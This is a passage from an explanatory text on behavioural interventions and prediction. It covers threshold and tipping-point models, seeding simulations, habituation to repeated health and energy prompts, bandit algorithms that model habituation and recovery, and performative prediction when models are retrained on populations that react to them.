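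His best-known example has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts alone, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would follow. That change would raise the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

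Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that, in general, a cascade reaches everyone only if, at each level L from 0 up to one less than the size of the group, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. The cascade stops at the first level where this condition fails. In the altered group, it fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower. They also point out that a very keen group can still do nothing. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, each waits for somebody else to start.

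This is a problem for any model that scores people one at a time. Suppose a nudge lowers one person's threshold by 1 in the altered group. All 100 people act if it goes to either of the two people with a threshold of 2, but nothing changes if it goes to anyone else. The value of the nudge depends on a gap in the thresholds of the whole group, which a record of a person's age or past behaviour would not reveal. A trial that randomised people within the group could also miss the effect, because a successful cascade leads the people without a nudge to act as well, so the comparison shows no difference. To detect it, the researcher would have to randomise whole groups.

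Granovetter's people respond with perfect precision, and the result depends on that. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the exact thresholds with probabilities and allowed people to stop as well as start:

probability of acting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage of the group already acting. The larger k is, the closer the curve comes to a sharp switch. With k = 0.2, people depart from what their exact threshold predicts in about 3 per cent of cases on average, mostly when L is close to T. In the altered group, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 now has a 45 per cent chance of joining after the first person acts, so the gap that stopped everyone before is easy to cross.

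In their simulations, this small amount of noise removed most of the unpredictability. It could also set off a cascade in a group with too few people willing to go first. Similarly, in the table for groups A and B, blurring the thresholds made the choice of target matter less. Both results come from formulas, so they don't show how sharp real thresholds are.

### Experiments on critical mass

A critical mass is the size at which a minority can change the behaviour of everyone else. Estimates from earlier theory and observation ranged from 10 to 40 per cent of a population, but nobody had varied the size of the minority in a controlled way. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) did so with 194 people recruited online and placed in ten groups of 20 to 30.

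In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was or saw what other pairs had chosen, yet each group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates, who always used the same alternative name.

In each of the five pairs of groups, one group had a larger minority of confederates than the other. Where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. Where they made up 25 to 27 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent of ordinary participants were using it, and at 31 per cent everyone was. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one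 more confederate than the minority that failed.

A simple rule explains most of people's choices. Each person remembers roughly the last 12 rounds and picks the name that would have paid best in them, which is normally the name that partners used most. If 15 per cent of partners use the new name, it will outnumber the old one in about 1 in 1,500 runs of 12 rounds. If 25 per cent use it, it will do so in about 1 in 70. Everyone who switches makes the new name more common for the others, so the rare early switches lead to more. Centola and colleagues calculated from this rule that the tipping point in a large population would be 24.3 per cent. People with longer memories would need a larger minority, though still well under half.

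The researchers don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal. Participants had no attachment to either name, and the payments gave them a strong reason to match their partners. People care much more about many real habits, which could make them more resistant to change. The experiment had only ten groups, but it shows that a real group can have a tipping point, and that one more person can matter a great deal near it and very little elsewhere.

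### The same seeding under different kinds of learning

A programme that wants to use this effect might persuade some people to adopt a behaviour and hope that others copy them. Veltri and Acerbi (2026), in *Social learning rules and the effectiveness of behavioural policy*, simulated this kind of "seeding" in populations of 400 artificial people, any of whom could copy any other. The control and seeded populations differed only in the share who had adopted the behaviour at the start, which was 5 per cent in the control population and 25 per cent in the seeded one. The table shows the average share of adopters after 150 steps, for populations in which everyone learned in the same way. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

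| How people learn | Control | Seeded | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy somebody at random | 6.1% | 26.7% | 20.5 |
| Copy people with prestige | 6.2% | 22.5% | 16.3 |
| Follow the majority | Near 0% | Near 0% | 0 |
| Copy people who seem to be doing better | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Seeding made no difference to final adoption in either group, but for opposite reasons. Among people who copied those doing better, the behaviour was beneficial enough to spread to everyone without seeding. Seeding made it spread sooner, but an evaluator who looked only at the end would have seen no benefit. Among people who followed the majority, the seeded behaviour died out.

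The rule for majority-followers has the same form as the latent-index model, with the share of adopters in place of motivation:

probability of adopting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(A − c)))

A is the share of the population that has adopted, and c is the threshold, which was 0.5 in the main simulation. If 25 per cent of people are seeded as adopters, each person has only about an 8 per cent chance of adopting in the next step. Adoption therefore falls to about 8 per cent, which lowers the chance further.

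The result is very different near the threshold. In one variation, 10 per cent had adopted at the start, the threshold was 0.4, and the programme seeded 30 per cent of the rest, bringing the total to 37 per cent. On the average path given by the formula, adoption in the seeded population rises from 37 per cent to 43, 56, 84 and then 99 per cent, while adoption in the control population falls from 10 per cent to about 2. The final difference was 97.5 percentage points. If the programme had seeded only 20 per cent of the rest, for a total of 28 per cent, adoption would fall in both populations according to the formula. Most combinations of settings that Veltri and Acerbi tried for majority-followers produced no final difference.

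A quarter of the population was enough to change a convention in the experiment with names, but far too little in the main simulation. This is partly because keeping a quarter of a population committed is a much stronger intervention than persuading a quarter of it once. Centola's confederates never gave up the new name, whereas the simulation's seeded majority-followers could drop the behaviour at the next step.

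Seeding still failed in a mix of learner types where 70 per cent of people were majority-followers, with adoption near zero in both the seeded and control populations even after 1,500 steps. The effect of copying people who seem to be doing better also depended on circumstances. When the behaviour brought no benefit on average and people could judge one another's results only roughly, 73 per cent of the seeded population ended up adopting it, compared with 32 per cent of the control population. When it made people worse off on average, it died out in both.

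Veltri and Acerbi describe the model as a proof of concept. It leaves out friendships, neighbourhoods and institutions, and the people in it never change how they learn. An agency cannot use it to work out how much seeding its own population needs. But the model shows how an average over many sites could mislead, since a programme might have no effect in nine towns and a very large one in the tenth.

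### Gradual change

Many behaviours can change by small amounts, without a threshold. A household can use 1 per cent less electricity, and a walker can add 500 steps to her day. When people change this way, a threshold in the data may come entirely from an outcome cut-off that somebody else chose. Even for yes-or-no decisions, the results of a blurred threshold are hard to tell from steady improvement. In the first table, a threshold explained almost nothing when the standard deviation was 4.

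Evidence on how people respond to decision cut-offs supports this doubt. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) examines the usual assumption that people know a rule exactly and do whatever benefits them most under it. Under this assumption, somebody with a credit score of 610 who needs 620 for a cheaper loan would raise it to exactly 620 if the loan were worth the effort, and otherwise do nothing. Scores would therefore cluster at 620, with a gap just below. American credit scores from 2003, when 620 was a common cut-off, show neither pattern. Similarly, the review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers come, but the distribution of ratings has no significant jump at the points where the rounding changes.

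While teachers controlled the final score, Regents exam scores piled up at or just above 65, with a gap just below. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that both the pile and the gap disappeared once teachers lost that control, although students still had good reason to reach 65. They propose a "noisy response" model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The combined response is then smooth, which also makes repeated retraining around a decision cut-off more likely to stabilise.

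These examples are better evidence of how well people can control an outcome than of how much they want it. A student cannot choose to score exactly 65, however much she wants to, but she can choose whether to file a form. Filing could therefore have a sharp threshold even though credit scores show no jump.

The most direct way to tell sharp from gradual responses is to give randomly chosen people nudges of different strengths. The table shows how many extra filings per 100 students this would produce in group B, which starts 1 below the line.

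| Strength of nudge | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.2 | 21.2 |
| 1.0 | 34.1 | 50.0 |

A gradual response grows roughly in step with the nudge, while a sharp one stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A trial that tests only one strength of nudge cannot reliably tell them apart, because the filing rate depends only on m and d, each divided by the standard deviation. For example, Group A gains 28.8 points from a nudge of 0.2 when the standard deviation is 0.25, and the same from a nudge of 0.8 when it is 1. A nudge with known units, such as payments of £1, £5 and £10, would at least let the researcher express the sharpness of the threshold in pounds.

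Repeated records of the same people can show whether the variation lies between people or within them. In group A, half the students file without a reminder. The same half might file every year while the others never do, or every student might have an even chance each year, depending on what else is happening in June. One year's records look the same in both cases. Over two years, 50 per cent of students would file both times in the first case but only 25 per cent in the second. If the variation lies between people, the same 8 students in every 100 need a reminder each year, and a good model might learn to find them, but if it comes from day-to-day luck, no model fitted in the winter could pick out the students who will need one.

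When an outcome cut-off may explain why only some people appear to change, researchers need the original measurements. If an app records only whether each user reached 10,000 steps a day, they can't tell whether a reminder increased everyone's steps by a similar amount or only those of people just short of 10,000.

Thresholds that depend on other people are harder to detect. An agency could send reminders to different proportions of students in many separate colleges to see whether the benefit per reminder jumps at some proportion. Veltri and Acerbi add that the agency would need to follow uptake over time and find out who observes whom, whose example people trust and whether others can see the results of the behaviour.

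## How responses fade, recover and drift

A trial measures how a prompt affects particular people at a particular time. A model trained on the results usually treats τ(x), the average effect for people with characteristics x, as fixed. It therefore predicts that the thirtieth reminder will have the same effect as the first, and that a reminder will have the same effect next year as it did this year.

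### Why an effect changes

Habituation is the weakening of a response to an intervention as it is repeated. Somebody who reads the first message from a fitness app may swipe away the thirtieth. After a few weeks without messages she may start reading them again, which is recovery. Both make the effect depend on a person's history of prompts, h, as well as her characteristics:

τ(x, h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, H = h]

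A trial that sends each person a single message estimates the message's effect only on people who haven't received earlier ones. A company that then sends the message every day is applying that estimate to people whose histories the trial never covered. Recovery can cause the opposite mistake. A model fitted to heavily prompted users will underestimate the message's effect after a break, and the company may abandon a message that it only needed to pause.

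Habit formation raises the other potential outcome, Y(0), because a person who repeats an action until it becomes automatic does it without a prompt. In the table of four kinds of people, she has moved from acting only if prompted to acting anyway. The next prompt has no effect on her, although earlier ones worked. A fully habituated person also has a treatment effect of zero, but he has moved to never acting. A model that estimates only the effect of the next prompt cannot distinguish between them, but they behave differently on days without a prompt, when she still acts and he does not.

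Outside events also change people's responses, regardless of how many prompts they have received. In the financial-aid experiment, reminders had nearly twice the effect in the second year as in the first, though the colleges and some of the messages had also changed. A larger first-year sample would have made that year's estimate more precise, but it could not have shown that the effect would change.

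### A model of repeated prompts

A small invented example shows how far a fixed effect can mislead. An app sends prompts to walk, and each prompt adds to a "load" that wears off with time:

load tomorrow = 0.8 × load today + 1 if the app sends a prompt today

effect of a prompt = 6 − load today

The load starts at 0, so the effect of the first prompt is 6 extra minutes of walking. With daily prompts, the next three add 5, 4.2 and 3.6 minutes. The load eventually settles at 5, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5, and each prompt then adds 1 minute.

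If the app prompts every other day, the load falls on the day between prompts. It settles at about 2.2, the solution of L = 0.8 × (0.8L + 1), and each prompt then adds about 3.8 minutes. The table compares the long-run results of five schedules with the forecast of a model fitted to the first prompt, in which every prompt adds 6 minutes.

| Schedule | Load when a prompt arrives | Minutes added by each prompt | Minutes added per two days | Forecast per two days |
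|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Days 1, 2 and 4 of every five | 2.6 to 3.0 | 3.2 on average | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Every other day | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Every third day | 1.3 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Once a week | 0.3 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The forecast ranks daily prompts first, but its estimate for them is six times too high, while its estimate for weekly prompts is nearly right. Weekly prompts actually provide four-fifths of the benefit of daily prompts with one-seventh as many messages.

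A randomised comparison of schedules could also lead to the wrong choice if it ended too soon. After two weeks, daily prompts have added a total of 37.9 minutes and alternate-day prompts 32.3. The alternate-day schedule takes about three weeks to catch up.

Responses recover fairly quickly in this example. Without prompts, the load halves about every three days, so after a seven-day break from daily prompting, a prompt adds 5 minutes instead of 1.

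Measuring the effect again each day would not fix the schedule. The effect never falls below 1 minute, so an app that sends a prompt whenever it would help that day will send one every day. This rule ignores how each prompt weakens later ones. A prompt adds 1 to the next day's load, 0.8 to the day after, 0.64 to the day after that, and so on. If the app prompts every day, a prompt adds 1 minute that day but takes a total of 5 minutes from later prompts. On the alternate-day schedule, an extra prompt on a rest day adds 3.2 minutes that day and takes 2.8 from later prompts, so a slightly busier schedule does a little better.

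These results depend on the chosen numbers. If the first prompt added 4 minutes of walking instead of 6, the effect of daily prompting would settle at a loss of 1 minute per message.

### The HeartSteps trial

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity suited to the user's situation. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports a six-week trial of it with 44 adults. At up to five user-chosen times a day, the app randomly selected whether to suggest a walk, suggest a break from sitting, or send nothing. The times were about 2.5 hours apart, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, and the app sent nothing to people who were unavailable, for instance because they were already walking.

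Researchers call this design a micro-randomised trial. An ordinary trial assigns each person once, but this one could assign each person up to 210 times. The outcome was the person's step count in the 30 minutes after each assignment, which averaged 253 steps.

| Suggestion | Extra steps at the start | Extra steps on average over the study |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 167 (66%) | 35 (14%, p = 0.06) |
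| Walk | 271 (107%) | 59 (24%, p = 0.02) |

Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect on steps. Walking suggestions had an effect at the start that was more than four times their average over the whole study. A model fitted to the first few days would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of six weeks of suggestions.

The decline fits habituation to the suggestions, but the novelty of a new app might also wear off at the same rate regardless of how many it sent. A micro-randomised trial can help to separate these explanations because chance determines how many suggestions each person has recently received. Researchers can then compare the effect of the next suggestion after a few days with many suggestions and after a few days with few. A separate weakness of the 30-minute outcome is that somebody who goes for a walk at two o'clock instead of four counts as a success,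 even if she walks no further that day.

### What lasted after the energy reports stopped

Some effects fade much more slowly. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied Opower's three longest-running home energy report programmes, which covered 234,000 households. About 107,000 of these received reports by post, mostly monthly or quarterly. After roughly two years, the programmes stopped sending reports to about 36,000 randomly chosen recipients and continued with the rest. Allcott and Rogers could therefore measure both how long the energy savings lasted and what further reports added.

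Meters at one site recorded electricity use every day. Soon after the first report arrived, households there cut their use by 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1 to 1.3 per cent. Those on quarterly reports had lost about half of this saving within two months. They cut their use again after the next report, then relapsed again. This cycle faded with repetition. Each of the first four reports produced an immediate cut of about 0.19 kilowatt-hours a day, but later ones produced less than a fifth of that.

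The total saving was still growing when the later reports went out, even though households' immediate response to them was small. Judged by that response alone, the later reports would have seemed nearly useless. Across the three sites, the saving averaged 0.44 to 0.64 kilowatt-hours a day in the first year, and 0.64 to 0.85 in the second year up to the point where some households' reports stopped. Those households still saved about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day on average over the next two to three years, or about 2 per cent of their use, though their saving shrank by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Households that kept getting reports saved 50 to 60 per cent more.

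Analysts for the electricity companies had usually assumed that savings would end when the reports stopped. On that assumption, two years of reports would save each household between $41 and $63. Allcott and Rogers observed savings of between $100 and $149. A model with a fixed effect per report can therefore exaggerate the immediate response to later reports and miss the savings that continue after the last one.

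Allcott and Rogers suggest that people formed habits or acquired equipment that saved electricity without further reminders. Large purchases explain little of the effect. At one site, 48 in every 1,000 households that received reports joined the company's schemes for efficient appliances and home improvements, compared with 44 in every 1,000 that did not, and the difference accounted for less than 2 per cent of the saving. The rest must have come from everyday behaviour and smaller purchases such as light bulbs, but the researchers could not tell from the data how much came from each.

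The findings support sending reports often at first and less often later. One site moved its continuing households to two reports a year, and their savings declined slightly. Because it sent so few reports, continuing the programme there cost 0.69 cents per extra kilowatt-hour saved, compared with 1.80 and 1.90 cents at the sites that kept the original frequency. These estimates assume that savings would continue to shrink at a steady rate after the study ended.

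The savings also varied with the season. They were larger in winter than in spring and autumn at all three sites, and at two sites they were larger in summer too. A company that applied its April estimate to January would underestimate the savings, whether or not people had become used to the reports.

Persistence on this scale may not carry over to phone prompts. A monthly letter is much less of a burden than five suggestions a day, and a household that buys an efficient light bulb saves electricity without doing anything more. The programmes were also among Opower's earliest, and early sites tended to respond more than later ones.

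### Separating habit from habituation

Suppose two people each walked 10 minutes a day before installing an app that prompts them to walk. Both now walk only 1 minute more on days with a prompt than on days without one. On days without a prompt, the first user still walks 10 minutes, but the second walks 25. The first may have become used to the prompts, and the second may have formed a habit. The app could try a new message or a pause with the first user, and it could send the second fewer prompts as long as it checks whether the habit lasts.

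If an app prompts everyone every day, researchers can't compare days with and without prompts. *HabitWalk* describes a 112-day trial that allows this comparison. Participants spent the first week planning when and where they would walk. On each later day, the app had a 50 per cent chance of sending a prompt and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of asking for a commitment. The researchers also measured the strength of each person's habit to test whether it explained any effect on daily steps.

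Even unprompted days need careful interpretation. If the second user's 25 minutes reflect the arrival of spring, other people's walking should have increased as well. A control group that never gets prompts can show how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

### Bandits that model habituation and recovery

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options and receives feedback only on the one it chose. It must balance trying uncertain options against using the one that has worked best so far. Most bandit algorithms assume that each option has a constant average reward. When people habituate, such an algorithm may settle on its best message, send it until it stops working, and learn nothing about how responses to the other messages have recovered.

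Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, give each message a state x that changes according to whether the app sends it:

x tomorrow = A × x today + B × (1 if the app sends the message today, otherwise 0) + K

Fixed limits keep x from growing without bound. If x is the effect that a prompt would have, the walking example has the same form, with A = 0.8, B = −1 and K = 1.2. Their algorithm, called ROGUE-UCB, works as follows:

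1. It sends each message once.
2. It uses all the past results to estimate each message's fixed qualities and its starting state, and from these it calculates the current state.
3. For each message, it finds the highest average reward today that is still reasonably consistent with the data.
4. It sends the message for which this figure is highest, then repeats steps 2 to 4 the next day.

The third step favours messages whose effects are still uncertain, so the algorithm keeps testing them. Mintz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the total reward lost because the true values are unknown grows only with the logarithm of time. For algorithms that assume constant rewards, the loss can grow in proportion to time.

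Suppose the walking app has two messages, each with its own load, and an algorithm sends whichever has the larger effect today. The app will alternate between them, so each message is sent every other day and adds 3.8 minutes each time, for a total of 7.6 minutes every two days instead of 2. But if people are tired of the app itself, both messages share a single load, and alternating gains nothing. The algorithm also ignores how sending a message today weakens later ones. With only one message and the option of sending nothing, it would still send the message every day.

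Mintz and colleagues tested ROGUE-UCB in simulations fitted to a five-month weight-loss trial, in which 30 people used an app that sent daily messages in five categories, such as building confidence and giving information. Across 1,000 simulated daily choices, ROGUE-UCB produced about 1,000 more steps a day than the next best algorithm. Only one of the other algorithms did better than choosing messages at random. However, the simulated patients habituated and recovered in the way that ROGUE-UCB assumes, so the result shows the advantage of knowing how people habituate but does not show that real people would walk another 1,000 steps. The theory also assumes that A, B and K are known, whereas an agency would have to estimate them.

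In a follow-up, *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) point out that an algorithm which quickly drops an unpromising message may collect too little data to estimate its effect. They therefore give every option a minimum probability of being chosen. In a simulated trial with 15 participants, the versions with a minimum had more than a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between options, while the versions without one fell short of that level. The minimum also led to a moderate loss of reward.

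Li and colleagues also ran simulations based on a workplace trial that sent messages to office workers every half-hour, encouraging them to stand or move. The simulated people stood for nearly a minute longer per half-hour with the new algorithm than with the next best method. An algorithm that ignored habituation did worse. As in the earlier paper, the simulated people followed the kind of model the algorithm was designed for.

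### Charging a prompt for its later cost

Another approach is to keep a simple bandit algorithm but change what it maximises. Oralytics, an app used with a sensor-equipped toothbrush, does this when deciding twice a day whether to send a message encouraging the user to brush well. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain that a method that planned many steps ahead would have too many quantities to estimate. Each person takes part for only 70 days, which gives 140 decisions, and brushing varies a lot.

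They therefore subtract a charge, C, from the measure of brushing quality, Q:

reward = Q − C

Q = the smaller of 180 and (seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard)

The limit of 180 stops the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. The charge applies only when the app sends a message. It depends on two averages over the previous 14 decisions, with more weight on the latest ones:

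- The app subtracts ξ₁ if the person's average brushing quality is above 111 and the share of decisions that led to a message is above 0.5.
- It also subtracts ξ₂ if that share is above 0.8, however well the person brushes.

The researchers expected good brushers to find messages annoying sooner, so they gave them a lower limit. They chose ξ₁ and ξ₂ by testing different values in simulations. In an invented example, a message adds 15 seconds of good brushing and the penalty ξ₂ is 20. If a poor brusher has had messages at 75 per cent of recent decisions, sending another gives a reward of 15. At 85 per cent, the penalty applies and the reward is −5, so the algorithm can learn to wait.

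The reward is a proxy that deliberately differs from the goal. The researchers still judge the algorithm by brushing quality alone, because they expect the penalty to improve brushing over the whole 70 days. If the penalty is too low, the app will wear people out, and if it is too high, the app will hold back messages that would have helped. Because the limits are fixed, the penalty also jumps from zero to its full amount, although irritation probably builds up gradually.

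The evidence for setting the penalty for sending messages was weak. The two earlier data sets covered 32 and 13 people, and neither study had sent any messages. The data could show how people normally brushed but not how quickly they would tire of messages, so that part of the design relied on expert judgement.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in use. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. An engineering fault spoiled the data from seven of them, leaving 72 for analysis. The algorithm pooled everyone's data, because one person's 140 decisions would have been too little to learn much from, and updated its estimates every Sunday. Pooling speeds up learning, but it can blur differences between people who tire quickly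 and people who don't.

Every morning the system also generated a message schedule for the next 70 days, and the phone downloaded the latest version when the participant opened the app. If a participant didn't open it, the phone used the last schedule it had. This protected the trial from network failures, but it left the most outdated schedules with participants who had stopped opening the app, some of whom may have been the most tired of it. The researchers planned to start the next phase, a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025.

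### Recent trials of health prompts

Newer trials give reasons to look beyond people's immediate reactions. *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)*, published in 2025, tested six weeks of messages meant to make people feel better about exercise. Participants' attitudes improved by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale, but their daily steps rose by 80, which was indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.79). Steps had peaked in the fifth week and dropped in the sixth, apparently because of a few extreme values. An algorithm that used attitude as its reward would still have recorded a success. These results compare the same people before and after, so they can't show what would have happened without the messages.

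Tailoring messages to a person's current state does not guarantee a benefit either. Oba, Moriishi and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot randomised trial of this approach, reported in *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Improving Physical Activity in Adults*. They note that earlier studies varied too much in design to establish how well it works.

Long trials can show whether effects last, but missing data become a problem. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (2025) used data from ten participants in the year-long HeartSteps II trial, who were selected partly because less than 40 per cent of their key data were missing. People who keep wearing a tracker and answering questions for a year may be those who tire of prompts most slowly. If so, a model fitted only to them would underestimate habituation in everyone else.

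### Targeting when field data shift

Changes in the population or its behaviour can also undermine a targeting rule that contacts each person only once. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020), in *Targeting Prospective Customers*, tested this with promotions meant to attract new customers. They trained seven common machine-learning methods on data from one large field experiment, and each method produced a rule for who should get which promotion. They then ran a second large field experiment to compare those rules with policies that treated everyone alike.

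Methods that explicitly modelled customers' responses had an advantage when the training data were good. The advantage vanished under either of two kinds of distribution shift, a change in the mix of customers (covariate shift) or a change in how the same kind of customer responds (concept shift). It also vanished when the firm lost detail by combining individual records into averages, or when some outcomes or groups were much rarer than others in the data.

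Simester and colleagues argue that the model-based methods had more to lose when the information in the training data became less reliable, because they had made better use of it. A simpler method is not always safer, since methods that tried to classify customers directly, by predicting which promotion suited each one, performed relatively poorly. As with Opower's early sites, the firm could not have detected the problem with a hold-out sample from the first experiment. It needed a second, later experiment to find out whether its preferred method was still worth using.

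## What happens when a model is retrained on people who react to it

When a model goes out of date, the organisation using it usually retrains it on the latest records. This works well if the change came from outside and then stopped. If the government shortens the financial-aid form, for example, the new model can learn from next year's records how students behave with the shorter form. The outcome is less certain when the model caused the change. A new model leads the college to help different students, those students behave differently, and the next records no longer match the ones the model learned from. Further retraining may bring the model and the data into line, or both may keep shifting indefinitely.

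### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named the problem and expressed it mathematically. Its main tool is the distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a scoring formula. D(θ) is the distribution of characteristics and outcomes that results when an institution acts on that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes this distribution is the same for every θ, whereas in performative prediction it depends on θ, usually in a way the institution does not know beforehand.

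People react to a model's predictions rather than its weights, and two neural networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the data distribution as depending on the predictions.

A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

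Z is a person's characteristics and outcome, and ℓ is a loss function, which measures how wrong the model is about that person. "Risk" here means prediction error, not baseline risk. There are two ways for a model to count as best:

- A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

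Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same arithmetic applies to an imaginary school. Half its pupils have strong records and half have weak ones. Without a model, 70 per cent of the strong group and 30 per cent of the weak group would pass an exam. Once the school uses a model, teachers encourage pupils with high predictions and neglect those with low ones. Every 10 points by which a prediction exceeds 50 per cent raises the pupil's real chance of passing by 2 points, and every 10 points below 50 lowers it by 2. If the model predicts 70 and 30 per cent, the actual pass rates become 74 and 26. Retraining changes the predictions to 74 and 26, then to 74.8 and 25.2, and they eventually settle at 75 and 25, at which point the model is stable.

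The optimal model predicts pass rates of 83.3 and 16.7 per cent for the two groups of pupils, but the actual rates are 76.7 and 23.3 per cent. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188. Its exaggerated predictions push the pass rates closer to 0 and 100 per cent, which makes individual results easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. The model is "optimal" only in minimising prediction error, and pupils with weak records do worse under it than under the stable model.

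A school can check whether a model is stable by using it, retraining it and seeing whether it changes. To check whether a model is optimal, the school would need to know how every other model would perform on the data produced by its own use. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason stable models are usually much easier to find than optimal ones.

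### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable model if the population does not react too strongly. The condition involves three quantities:

- *Sensitivity, ε,* limits how strongly the population reacts. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other. When only a yes-or-no outcome changes, it is just the difference between the two shares of "yes".
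- *Smoothness, β,* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Moving the model or a person's data by one unit changes the slope by at most β.
- *Strong convexity, γ,* is the least amount by which the loss curves upward. A strongly convex loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

The reasoning has three steps:

1. Two models that differ by d produce data that differ by at most εd.
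2. Because the loss is smooth, the slope of the average loss differs by at most βεd between the two sets of data.
3. Because the loss curves upward by at least γ, a difference of that size in the slope can move its lowest point by at most βεd ÷ γ.

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. If this factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. For a model that predicts a single probability and uses squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε has to be less than 1, which means that changing the prediction by one percentage point must change the real outcome by less than one point.

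Retraining can fail if any of the three requirements does not hold, even when the population's reaction is weak. In one of the paper's examples, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y equals εθ, and the loss is βyθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so the best choice is always at one end of the range. After any positive θ, retraining gives −1, then 1, then −1 again, however small ε is.

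These results assume unlimited data. For finite samples of people, Perdomo and colleagues prove only that retraining gets close to the stable model, and their proof requires large samples in every round and a limit on ε that is twice as strict.

### A cut-off compared with gradual help

Suppose every student in a group has a 60 per cent chance of missing the financial-aid deadline without help and a 30 per cent chance with it. The college fits its first model to records from before it offered any help, so the model predicts a risk of 0.6. The college helps every student whose predicted risk is above 0.5, so they all get help, and 30 per cent miss the deadline. Retrained on that year's results, the model predicts 0.3, so nobody gets help the next year, and 60 per cent miss the deadline. The prediction keeps alternating between 0.6 and 0.3 each time the model is retrained. Perdomo and colleagues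 give a more extreme example, in which the prediction alternates between 1 and 0.

No prediction is stable here, because any prediction above 0.5 produces a risk of 0.3 and any other produces a risk of 0.6. Moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.501 changes the risk by 0.3. An even smaller step across 0.5 changes it just as much, so no finite ε can bound the change in risk relative to the change in prediction.

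Now suppose the college gives each student help with a probability equal to the predicted risk, by drawing lots. Then

next prediction = 0.6 − 0.3 × current prediction

If the first prediction is 0.6, retraining gives 0.42, 0.474, 0.458 and 0.463, and the predictions settle at 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.46. The sensitivity is 0.3, well below the limit of 1. The table also includes two rules in which the chance of help rises steadily across a band of predicted risks.

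| Chance of getting help | Sensitivity | Successive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the predicted risk | 0.3 | 0.60, 0.42, 0.47, 0.46, settling at 0.46 |
| Rises from 0 at a risk of 0.3 to 1 at 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.60, 0.38, 0.54, 0.42, settling at 0.47 |
| Rises from 0 at a risk of 0.4 to 1 at 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.60, 0.30, for ever |
| All above 0.5, nobody else | No finite value | 0.60, 0.30, 0.60, 0.30, for ever |

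The third rule has no jump, but it is so steep that the predictions behave exactly as they do with a cut-off. This rule does have a stable prediction, at 0.48, but retraining that starts from 0.6 never reaches it.

Slower retraining can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, which reviews 84 works on performative prediction, describes a version that penalises large changes from one model to the next. Suppose the college moves its prediction only halfway to the retrained value each year. The predictions then settle quickly at 0.48 under the third rule, but under the cut-off they end up alternating between about 0.4 and just over 0.5, so the college still helps everybody one year and nobody the next.

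Training on every past year instead of only the latest has a similar result. With the cut-off, the average over all years settles near 0.5, but the college helps everyone one year in three and nobody in the other two, so the prediction is wrong every year.

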